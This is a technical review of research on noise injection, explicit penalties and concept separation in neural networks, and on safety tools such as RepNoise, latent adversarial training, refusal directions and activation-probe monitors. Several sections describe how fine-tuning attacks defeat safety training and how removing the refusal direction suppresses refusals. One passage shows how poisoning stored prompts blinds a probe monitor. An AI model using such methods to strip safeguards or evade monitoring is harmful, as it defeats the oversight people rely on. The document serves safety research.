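These results fit the earlier formula for a linear readout, tr(VᵀΣV), in which noise penalises readouts that rely on the noisy directions. The later layers learned to ignore whatever the blur disturbed. The experiment shows that the shape of the noise can matter more than its presence, and that a shape estimated from one kind of example may not work for another. It cannot show whether shaped noise separates features, because Preble and colleagues froze the earlier layers, so no feature direction in the noisy layer could move.

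### Dropout has largely left language-model pretraining

Dropout used to be standard in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the fall in dropout rates from 50% in the first work on dropout in 2012 to 10% in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. No dropout is reported for later open models such as LLaMA. Its use declined mainly because large models now usually see each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it, and dropout's main purpose was to prevent memorisation.

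Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, another language model, with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and reading comprehension. They also scored slightly higher on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

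The study also tested how easily editing methods could change what BERT had learned, such as its answer to a factual question, however the question was phrased. One method, MEND, changes the network's weights and succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. Another, ReFT, changes the activations within a small subspace, and dropout made no significant difference to how well it worked.

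Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes the network store several independent copies of a fact, so changing one leaves the others in place. This agrees with the theory that dropout favours redundancy, but they did not look for the copies. If their explanation is right, the redundancy that protects a concept from damage can also make the concept harder to remove. The ReFT result suggests that the difficulty depends on the editing tool.

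Dropout is still useful when text is scarce and the model has to train on it many times. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists carefully tuned dropout among the remedies for overfitting here, and studies other random changes to the training task. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) argues for regularising some tokens more than others, depending on how predictable they are. Both papers treat noise as a way to learn more from scarce text. For most large models, noise meant to rearrange concepts would have to be added to current practice, probably during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining.

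NEFTune (2023) added random noise to a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens, while fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Its developers wanted to improve the model's answers and mainly evaluated their quality. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists many other methods that trained language models on embeddings perturbed by an adversary, to improve robustness or performance on new data.

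### Perturbing every layer during safety training

More recent safety methods disturb the hidden layers themselves. One of them, *Vaccine*, addresses the risk that when companies let customers fine-tune their models, a few harmful examples in a customer's data can undo the safety training. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that such fine-tuning changes the activations the model produces for its original safety-training examples. They call this change harmful embedding drift and measure it as the distance between the activations before and after fine-tuning.

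Vaccine prepares the model for this drift. At each step of safety training, it processes a batch of malicious requests paired with safe answers, and calculates how the loss depends on the activations in every layer. It then processes the batch again, this time shifting each layer's activations in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and updates the weights so that the model still gives the safe answers. The shift in layer l is

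ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, g combines the gradients from all layers, and ρ sets the size.

Huang and colleagues added noise during the safety training of Llama 2 7B, an open language model, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to 48% of malicious requests, compared with 55% for a model that had ordinary safety training before the same fine-tuning. Its activations also moved less during fine-tuning, but that doesn't show whether safe and harmful concepts overlapped less.

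They also replaced the calculated shifts with random Gaussian noise, which worked much worse. At one strength, random noise left 54% of answers unsafe and reduced accuracy on the customer's task to 70%. A calculated shift left 49% unsafe with 94% accuracy. The strongest random noise reduced unsafe answers to 17%, but accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers.

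A follow-up, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), examines whether it is enough to perturb only selected layers, which would save memory. "Targeted" refers to the choice of layers, not to targeting a concept.

### Noise that hides harmful information

Vaccine failed against stronger attacks in later tests. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B entirely on harmful examples. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the model's answers had an average harmfulness score of about 0.73 with Vaccine and 0.74 without it. Vaccine's developers had tested it less harshly, with at most a fifth of the examples harmful when they varied the proportion.

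Rosati and colleagues proposed a different defence, RepNoise, for developers who publish a model's weights and cannot control how others use them. Its loss has three parts. One makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, and another preserves its performance on harmless text. The third trains every layer to make its activations on harmful text match the distribution of Gaussian noise. If all harmful inputs produced the same distribution, the activations would contain no information about which input had produced them.

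RepNoise therefore uses noise differently from every method described so far. It trains the model to imitate noise on harmful text only, rather than using noise to disturb the activations while the model runs.

The defence worked well against attacks resembling its training data. After the same 10,000-example attack, the harmfulness score was 0.12, and scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Attacks with higher learning rates and more data could still defeat it, as could harmful questions from a different dataset. The defence also depended on changing the early layers, since it gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten or so during the defence training.

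They also plotted the last layer's representations along their two main directions of variation. Harmful and harmless texts remained separable along one direction, but the harmful texts had collapsed into a much smaller region. They then trained linear probes on each layer to tell harmful from harmless inputs. The probes were significantly less accurate than on the original model, and fine-tuning the defended model on harmful data did not restore their accuracy.

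Less accurate probes are a good sign for a developer who fears that others will retrain the model, but a problem for one who wants to monitor the model through its activations, because monitoring relies on the same information. A 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, groups RepNoise with defences that eliminate harmful representations. Noise meant to make a concept easier to find would instead have to keep the concept's signal strong while reducing what other features add to its readout.

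A model can resist retraining without having the concept hidden. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) compares two later defences that do not use noise, and the more resistant one also showed a clearer separation between harmful and harmless activations.

### Worst-case perturbations and the direction of refusal

Casper and colleagues studied latent adversarial training, a form of adversarial training that shifts the activations of a single hidden layer, rather than the input, by at most a fixed distance. Unlike RepNoise, it needs no examples of the failures it is meant to prevent.

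One study tested latent adversarial training on an image classifier, a classifier of violent text, and Llama 2 7B, where it perturbed the fourth of 32 layers. The researchers first planted trojans, hidden triggers that produce a chosen response, and then trained each model on clean or desirable data. All their measurements were of behaviour: ordinary performance, response to the triggers, and either resistance to attacks or the tendency to produce undesirable text. Latent adversarial training usually gave better combinations of performance and robustness than perturbing the inputs or embeddings, but in some runs with Llama, every method tested strengthened the trojans.

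One control used random shifts of the same length, which usually did worse than the adversary's shifts. As in the toy model, little of a random shift lies along any one direction that matters. Studies of safety training often call adversarial shifts "noise", but the success of those shifts is weak evidence that random noise would help. In both Vaccine and latent adversarial training, the random version worked less well.

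*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measures how this training affects a safety-relevant concept. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a language model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Abbas and colleagues took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair, and calculated which directions accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

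| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Adversarial training of the embeddings | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The researchers found refusal concentrated in two directions, although they had expected the perturbations to spread it over more. This is the most direct evidence so far that perturbing activations can change how a language model represents a safety-relevant concept.

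This result does not show that the concept became better separated. Abbas and colleagues did not measure how much the refusal directions overlap with those of other concepts, such as violence as a topic. In plots of the two directions along which activations vary most, harmful and harmless instructions looked less separable than before. Both findings can be true, because those two directions need not be the ones that distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

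Concentrating a concept in one direction helps developers find it, but also makes it easier for attackers to find and delete. Removing the refusal direction computed from the latent-adversarial model suppressed refusals more effectively in all three versions than removing a direction computed from another version. The study covers only one model, and its results may not hold for newer or larger ones.

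### Randomly removing one direction

The closest approach to targeted noise on a language-model concept is DeepRefusal, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces. During fine-tuning, it removes the refusal direction from the activations at random. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, a removal can be written as

h′ = h − b(r·h)r

where b is 1 with some chosen probability and 0 otherwise. This is dropout applied to a direction in place of a neuron.

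Its developers first tried updating the direction during training, but the estimates were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so they calculated one direction in advance and kept it fixed. They argue that this limits side effects on other concepts because they can be sure the direction they remove is the one for refusal.

If b is 1 with probability p, the disturbance along r has variance p(1 − p)(r·h)², which is zero when refusal is absent from the activations and largest when it is strongly present. SONI, by contrast, is designed to avoid disturbing its target. By the same reasoning as for ordinary dropout, removing r at random should lead the model to rebuild refusal from other directions, so that it still refuses when an attacker deletes r. That may make refusal more robust, but it would tend to spread the concept across more directions, whereas isolating it would mean removing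 other features from r.

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether targeted noise separates a concept from others in a language model. Such a test would need to compare noise along the concept's direction with equally strong noise in all directions and with no noise. It would also need to measure, with the noise switched off, how much other features contribute to the concept's readout before and after training.

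## Do explicit training penalties separate concepts better than noise does?

Explicit penalties probably separate concepts better than noise does, at least when the aim is to keep other features off a concept's direction. A penalty can measure and reduce what the network writes along that direction, whereas plain noise mainly changes what later layers read from it. Three recent methods build the desired geometry into the loss. None of the three studies also tested targeted noise or tried to separate a concept like deception, so the comparison has to draw on separate experiments.

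### Choosing a concept's place in advance

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose where a concept will go and train the network to put it there. Their network is an autoencoder that compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and reconstructs the colour from them. It rescales each compressed vector z to length 1, so only the direction of z carries information.

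The loss adds two kinds of term to the reconstruction error. One, a separation term, applies to every example and averages (z_i·z_j)^100 over all pairs in a batch. Because the power is so high, the term affects only near-duplicates: before averaging, a pair with cosine 0.99 contributes 0.37, and a pair with cosine 0.9 contributes 0.00003. The term spreads examples over the sphere but does not make features orthogonal.

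The anchor term applies only to examples with a label for the concept. For the concept "red" and a chosen direction v, it is

1 − z·v

which is 0 when z points along v and 2 when it points the opposite way. If a concept needs several dimensions, a similar term penalises the squared components of z outside a chosen subspace.

On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples (about 0.09%) carried the label "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable, and pure red received one only 8% of the time. But the task was easier than the 0.09% suggests, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours. Pure red came up about 190 times and received its label about 15 times, and most of the other labels went to very similar shades.

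Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the component along v from the activations while the network runs. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from that dimension. The table shows how much each method raised the squared error, which was close to zero beforehand.

| Training and removal method | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
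|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing red completely should give an error of about 0.25 if the network outputs mid-grey instead, and about 0.33 if it outputs a random colour. By that standard, both methods removed most or all of red.

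With the anchor alone, the network put red in the right place but put cyan opposite it on the same axis, so ablation destroyed cyan as well. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves almost nothing of a cyan vector, and rescaling the remainder to full length makes the output nearly arbitrary. Suppression spared cyan only because Fraser and Wielopolski designed it to ignore activations that point away from v. A plain projection would have damaged both colours.

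Two repulsion terms, which apply to every example and need no labels, reserved the dimension for red. One penalises the squared component of z along the red axis, and the other penalises pointing opposite to red. Repulsion was strong early in training to clear the axis, then weakened so that the anchor could move red into the empty space. Ablation then removed red and left cyan intact.

Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked for the method's terms, so they adjusted the schedules by hand while watching the geometry develop. All 60 training runs with repulsion produced the intended layout, but ablation removed red more selectively in some runs than in others. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the removal. Similarity explained an average of 86% of the variation in error (standard deviation 15 percentage points), compared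 with 95% (2 points) for suppression in the anchor-only runs. The table shows the most selective of the best-performing models in each set.

The test also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is isolating one concept when the network has too few dimensions to store everything separately. A colour consists of three independent numbers, and the network had at least four dimensions to store them in, so it could isolate red without losing other information. The toy model has to fit five features into two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that language may need a larger share of labels, and that a language model might carry a concept past the anchored layer through its residual connections, which pass information around each layer's processing.

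### Penalising every overlap in a dictionary

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, worked with a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. They started with a sparse autoencoder that had 65,536 dictionary directions and used at most 20 of them to rebuild each activation vector. The directions f_j are the columns of its decoder. They tuned this autoencoder on a set of mathematics problems with the loss

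relative reconstruction error + λ Σ_{i<j} (f_i·f_j)²

To save computation, they calculated the sum over 1,024 randomly chosen directions at each step. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the autoencoder after layer 12 of 26, and fine-tuned the language model around it. Everything the later layers received from that point was now a combination of the penalised directions, so the autoencoder constrained the model's activations, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder only describes them.

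The penalty discourages overlap between directions because adding α times direction f_l to the activations changes the reading along f_j by α(f_j·f_l). With directions of length 1 and α = 200, the setting that worked best in the experiments, an overlap of 0.05 shifts the reading along f_j by 10.

Overlap between directions fell steadily as λ increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly. Another language model matched descriptions of features to the text that activated them with about 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, and this did not change significantly either.

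Miller and colleagues tested editing with 12 features that represented men's first names. In 30 word problems, they switched off the feature for the name in the question and switched on another, which gave 3,960 combinations. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 70.9% of the time, up from 60.1% without the penalty. The old name almost never appeared with any version of the model, so in this test the penalty made inserting a concept easier, but removal already worked without it.

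The directions still cannot all be orthogonal, because there are 65,536 of them in 2,304 dimensions. The bound on overlap given earlier implies that the squared interference per direction must average at least 27.4 for unit-length directions. With half as many directions, the minimum is 13.2. Dropping features is therefore one way to reduce the penalty, and the share of dictionary features that never activated rose with λ. At an even stronger penalty, the autoencoder used less than half as many features as it did without one. Miller and colleagues think that a more orthogonal dictionary needs fewer features, but say that the unused ones could also result from training difficulties.

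They also hope that the penalty makes the dictionary unique, so that only one combination of features can explain an activation. A known theorem guarantees this for combinations of up to K features if

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. For K = 20, μ must be below 0.026. The smallest value possible for a dictionary of this size is about 0.020, and random directions would have a largest overlap of about 0.13. The guarantee would therefore require a nearly perfect arrangement, and because the penalty adds up squared overlaps, a low total doesn't rule out a few large ones.

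The results also come from a narrow kind of text. When Miller and colleagues repeated the procedure on Wikipedia articles, the model predicted text about as well as one without the autoencoder, but the text it generated was often factually wrong. A model fine-tuned on the same articles without an autoencoder did not have this problem. Miller and colleagues suspect that the articles contain more concepts than the dictionary can hold. If so, the errors come from the autoencoder rather than the penalty.

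### Moving unwanted variation out of the way

Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, wanted to separate what distinguishes classes of images from everything that varies within a class. Their main penalty can be written as

Σ_c φ_cᵀ Σ_w φ_c

where φ_c is the average activation for class c, multiplied by how common the class is, and Σ_w is the covariance of the activations within classes. This has the same form as tr(VᵀΣV), the penalty that noise in a hidden layer adds to the loss. The class directions take the place of the readouts, and natural variation within each class takes the place of the added noise. The difference is that the network itself produces Σ_w, so it can reduce the penalty by moving this variation into other directions. It cannot move noise whose direction an engineer has fixed.

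They applied the penalty to the 512-dimensional layer before the output of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and trained it on pictures of eight types of blood cell. They then tested it on pictures with 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. Average accuracy on the corrupted pictures was 61.0%, compared with 57.9% with weight decay alone. Accuracy on clean pictures was slightly lower, at 97.4% compared with 97.8%.

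The geometry changed much more than the accuracy. With the penalty, 16% of the disturbance from corruption lay in the subspace that distinguished the classes, compared with 61% without it. Kirti and Zylberberg then used separate validation pictures to find the ten directions that corruption disturbed most, and projected them out of the test activations. This raised the accuracy of the networks trained with the penalty from 60.9% to 69.3%. It made the networks trained without the penalty less accurate, because it also removed information about the classes.

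The effect of image corruption therefore became removable, not a concept. That effect was also largely specific to each kind of corruption, so directions found for one kind helped little against another. To apply the method to deception, a developer might treat honest and deceptive text as the classes and try to keep topic and tone out of the direction that distinguishes them. That would require a label for every training example, and the penalty needs every class in every batch. Kirti and Zylberberg trained only three networks per condition, all with the same architecture.

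A second penalty in the same study pushed the class averages towards right angles to each other. It produced the most orthogonal classes and scored highest on the study's measure of separation between signal and noise, but it did not improve accuracy on clean or corrupted pictures. Kirti and Zylberberg suggest that enforcing strict orthogonality discards useful features that real classes share.

### Comparison with targeted noise

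SONI, the targeted-noise method tested in toy models, is the closest noise-based equivalent.

| | Targeted noise (SONI) | Sparse Concept Anchoring | Orthogonality penalty | Signal-noise factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers know the concept in advance? | Yes, and its direction | Yes, but they choose the direction | No, people name features afterwards | They must know the classes, but not the unwanted variation |
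| Labels | None if the direction is known; otherwise enough to estimate it | 83 in 96,064 draws | None for the penalty | Every training image |
| Access to the loss | Not needed, but needs access to a hidden layer | Needed | Needed for the autoencoder | Needed |
| Control over the result | Good with about one active feature per input, poor with more | Sets the location; exclusive use needs repulsion | Reduces overlap in general, with no priority for any concept | Clears the class directions, but does not choose where the variation goes |
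| Measured cost | Two of five features lost in the smallest model; small rise in average error | Almost no reconstruction error, with room to spare | No significant loss in mathematics; more unused features | 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on clean images |

The entries in the last row are not comparable because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The difference in control is more informative. SONI estimates whether its target is active from the angle of the activation vector, and this estimate is wrong when several features occur together. A label indicates whether the target is active regardless of what else is in the input.

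Anchoring also removes the need to find the concept's direction first. SONI takes that direction from a model that has already learned the concept, and a poor estimate would put the noise in the wrong place. Orthogonality regularisation needs no prior knowledge of the concepts, so it may help with ones that nobody thought to label, but it spreads its penalty over about two billion pairs of directions.

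### Is it an advantage to leave the loss alone?

*SONI Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection* says noise is attractive because it requires no change to the loss function, and calls custom penalties for large language models "generally intractable". This convenience is a real benefit, and *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022), which studies small random changes to a network's weights, also recommends noise partly because it is easy to add to existing training code.

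Adding noise changes the training objective even if the code for the loss stays the same, because noise adds an implicit penalty. Developers who add noise are therefore choosing a penalty too, and may not have checked what it contains. Explicit penalties may also be tractable, since Miller and colleagues used one to reshape a layer of a model with about two billion parameters. Their whole procedure took about 24 hours on four processors.

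The practical difference is also small for targeted noise. SONI already needs code that compares the activation vector h with the target direction u. The same code could calculate (u·h)² and add it to the loss for inputs that do not contain the concept. If one feature is active at a time, the average of this penalty is

Σ_{j≠t} p_j (u·w_j)²

where t is the target and p_j is the average squared value of feature j. These are exactly the overlaps that cause false alarms in a probe along u. Plain noise along u penalises only the readouts. The explicit penalty also leaves out inputs that contain the target, so it does not directly shorten the target as plain noise does.

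This penalty needs labels to identify the inputs without the concept. Fraser and Wielopolski avoid these labels by applying the penalty to every input, but this also pushes the concept itself away, so they need an anchor to pull it back. No one has compared either version with SONI in the same model.

### What noise adds beyond a penalty

For linear readouts and squared error, the penalty exactly equals the noise's average effect on the loss, so noise adds only randomness to the training updates. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this randomness helps. Camuto and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on two sets of photographs, and those trained with an approximate formula for the penalty did consistently better on new images than those trained with Gaussian noise.

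Dropout in language models gave the opposite result. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) averaged each update over several random dropout patterns. This makes the updates less random but leaves the average objective unchanged. The more patterns they averaged, the worse the models predicted new text. Adding the lost randomness back to the updates restored the models' performance.

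The kind of noise seems to matter. In a simple model, *Shape Matters* (2020) proves that noise whose size depends on the weights can lead training to a sparse solution, while Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction cannot. These studies measured prediction error or sparsity, not overlap between features. The best evidence that random updates can affect overlap is still the earlier experiment in which label noise made feature directions orthogonal in a network with enough dimensions for all of them.

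A stronger argument for noise is that the standard penalty on gradients may not reproduce its effect. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024), Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi challenge the long-held view that such a penalty is equivalent to noise in the weights. They trace the difference to a part of the loss's curvature that researchers often ignore because it vanishes once the network fits its training data perfectly. Leaving out such a term sometimes does no harm, though, since Wei and colleagues dropped a similar one from their formulas and still matched dropout's performance.

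The formula also misses effects of ReLUs, and these don't necessarily favour orthogonal features. For example, suppose the toy model has no offsets, features of length 1 and isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. When one feature is fully active, the average squared output for an inactive one is 0.125 if the two are at right angles, 0.019 if they are 120° apart and 0.001 if they point in opposite directions. Noise therefore favours opposed pairs over orthogonal ones as long as features seldom occur together, unless a negative offset suppresses the unwanted output just as well. In the colour experiment, ablating red destroyed cyan because the two were an opposed pair.

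These averages have an exact formula for a single ReLU but not for a deep network, where estimating the penalty by adding noise takes little compute. This is probably the best reason to use noise when the goal is a network that tolerates disturbances of a known kind.

Noise also weights its penalty by how the network uses its activations. An orthogonality penalty adds 0.04 for an overlap of 0.2 whether two features occur together in one input in ten or one in a million. Noise penalises a direction only to the extent that disturbing it changes the outputs on real inputs. Dropout gives more weight to larger activations and to outputs the model is uncertain about. Wei and colleagues found that weighting by uncertainty was important to dropout's success, because other weightings worked less well. But they could also write this weighting as a formula, so the weighting itself doesn't require noise.

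Weighting by use has a serious drawback for safety, because it reflects what matters for the training task, and recognising deception may contribute little to that task. A probe that developers add after training has no effect on the outputs during training, so noise doesn't directly train the network to reduce interference with the probe's reading. A penalty on (u·h)² does, because it measures that interference.

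## Would better-separated concepts make safety tools more reliable?

Better separation would probably reduce the side effects of steering and fine-tuning, and it would remove one cause of false alarms. But many current monitor failures would remain. Linear probes already rank harmful text above harmless text quite well in most of the models researchers have tested. Monitors fail more often because the alarm threshold no longer fits after the model changes, or because the probe learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its training examples, than because the concepts are poorly separated. A single direction may also capture only part of a concept like deception.

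### Fine-tuning that spreads to nearby features

The best evidence that overlap matters comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. A model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain this as interference. Suppose fine-tuning pushes the activations by an amount α along the direction d_t of the insecure-code feature. The reading of another feature j then changes by

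α(d_j·d_t)

Steering shifts the readings of other features in the same way. The closer a toxic feature is to the code feature, the more its reading rises. The argument assumes that each feature's readout direction equals its feature direction. If they differ, the reading changes by α(v_j·d_t), which can be zero even when the feature directions overlap, as in the cat and happy example. The argument also treats fine-tuning as a simple shift in the activations, although it changes the weights of many layers.

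To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most correlated with insecure code, with secure code and with toxic text. They measured the cosine similarity between each code feature and its closest toxic feature, then averaged these values. They also asked the fine-tuned models eight open questions, such as "What is your wish?", and counted the misaligned answers. The models gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

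| Model | Closeness to toxic features: secure code | Closeness to toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

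In every model, insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were. The cosines for secure code are about what chance would give. In the 2,304 dimensions of the smallest Gemma model, the closest of 100 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05. Bad advice about health, careers and law gave similar results to insecure code.

The number of misaligned answers fits the theory less well. Within the Gemma family, the number falls as closeness falls, but Llama has the highest closeness and fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. In the smallest Gemma model, the features for secure code were no closer to toxic features than chance would predict, but secure code still produced 56 misaligned answers, so something other than this overlap must have contributed.

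Minegishi and colleagues then removed training examples from a mixture of secure and insecure code. Dropping the half whose features were closest to toxic ones cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Dropping a random half left 84, and letting a language model choose what to drop left 59. Closeness to toxic features therefore helps identify risky data. But the filter changed the data, not the distance between features, so the result doesn't show that moving the features apart would have prevented the harm. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that a causal test would have to change that distance directly. A method that separated the two sets of features before fine-tuning would make that test possible.

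Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the features are close because people discuss insecure code in forums where hostile language is common. If so, the overlap may help the model predict ordinary text, and separating the features might make those predictions worse.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm.

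Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of harmful prompts with 1% false alarms. If an update to the model lowers every score by 1, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold catches only 37% of harmful prompts. If the update raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 9%.

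Real models show the same pattern. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from benign prompts in safety-tuned models, then applied them unchanged after further fine-tuning had made the models stop refusing harmful requests. The probes' AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997 across 24 combinations of layer and fine-tuning run in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.750 and 0.995 in a wider set of 72 combinations from six models.

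The old thresholds did much worse. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, and was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases. The further the scores had moved as a group, the lower the accuracy tended to be. Setting a new threshold from benign prompts alone helped in many cases but made some worse. In a stricter test on Llama with prompts the probe had never seen, the new threshold raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%.

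Two comparisons in the study make the high AUROCs less impressive. A classifier using only which words each prompt contained reached about 0.84. Base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-tuned versions, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976. This ability therefore comes mostly from pretraining, and models can keep it while complying with harmful requests. These results concern only one of the three meanings of "separable", which is whether a concept is linearly readable.

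Ordinary model updates can also make a threshold unreliable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to give a 1% false-alarm rate, then tested them on later versions of public models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, in a Mistral model whose AUROC fell by only 0.006. Another Mistral update cut the detection rate from 74% to 37% with a similarly small change in AUROC. Updates can also worsen a probe's rankings. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan found that fine-tuning often reduced a frozen probe's AUROC enough for the probe to count as out of date.

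Near-orthogonality does not prevent these shifts when the disturbance is large enough. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model on safety data and measured how far the average activation for benign prompts moved. In one run, the movement was nearly orthogonal to the probe direction, with a cosine of only 0.04. But its length was 51, in units that give each neuron a standard deviation of 1, so its component along the probe direction was still about 2.1. False-alarm rates in that run were typically off target by a factor of about ten across the layers.

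If no other feature wrote along a direction, that direction would be protected from such movements, but nothing in an ordinary update would keep it clear. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts is much easier, and it returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. However, the stored prompts must be trustworthy. A threshold set for 1% false alarms sits just below the highest-scoring 1% of the stored prompts, so when Shire and Kim filled that 1% with high-scoring harmful prompts, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of other harmful prompts.

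### Does fine-tuning blur the distinction?

Lee and colleagues found that harmful and benign prompts remained distinguishable inside the model after fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, reporting that fine-tuning blurred the distinction between benign and malicious representations in Llama 2 7B, especially when the training data contained more malicious examples. The two studies used different models and data, but they differ mainly in what they measured.

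Tan and colleagues divided the distance between the average benign and average malicious activations by the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average. This ratio includes the spread in every direction, most of which a linear probe can ignore. Suppose the two averages are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. A probe along that line has an AUROC of 0.998. If the other directions contribute a total variance of 15, the typical distance is √(1 + 15) = 4 and the ratio is about 1. If fine-tuning raises that total to 63, the typical distance becomes 8 and the ratio falls to about 0.5, but the probe's AUROC stays the same.

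They also measured how often the model refused when they generated text directly from a middle layer. Before fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all malicious requests from about layer 20 onwards. After fine-tuning with more malicious data, the refusal rate was below 20% even at layer 30. This measures whether the activations still lead to refusal, and they can stop doing so while a probe still ranks prompts correctly.

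Tan and colleagues also changed the geometry when they compressed fine-tuned models to use fewer bits. They adjusted the compression to preserve benign activations and push malicious ones further onto the malicious side of a probe's boundary. On a harmfulness score where lower is safer, the resulting models averaged 7.6, compared with 37.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and lost less than one percentage point of task accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that changing the geometry can change behaviour. But strengthening the signal of malicious prompts may simply trigger refusal more reliably, without necessarily reducing the overlap between the direction for malicious content and those for other concepts.

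Measures of this kind don't always track a model's behaviour, either. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models (language models that screen prompts for harm) on harmless instructions. A ratio similar to Tan and colleagues' fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in LlamaGuard. In WildGuard it rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, while the refusal rate dropped from 35% to 5%. In Granite Guardian, both the ratio and the refusal rate fell to zero, but the model's outputs had become incoherent, so it had probably lost much more than one distinction. The refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, so small differences between the models mean little.

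### How well do probes work as monitors?

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) informed the use of probes against misuse in Google's public Gemini models. The main alternative to probes is text monitors, which are separate language models that read the conversation.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four types of probe with two text monitors on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probes had AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982, and the text monitors had 0.995 and 0.996. With thresholds meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 74–93% of harmful responses, but their actual false-alarm rates were 2.5–6.8%. The text monitors caught 93–95%, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 2.1%.

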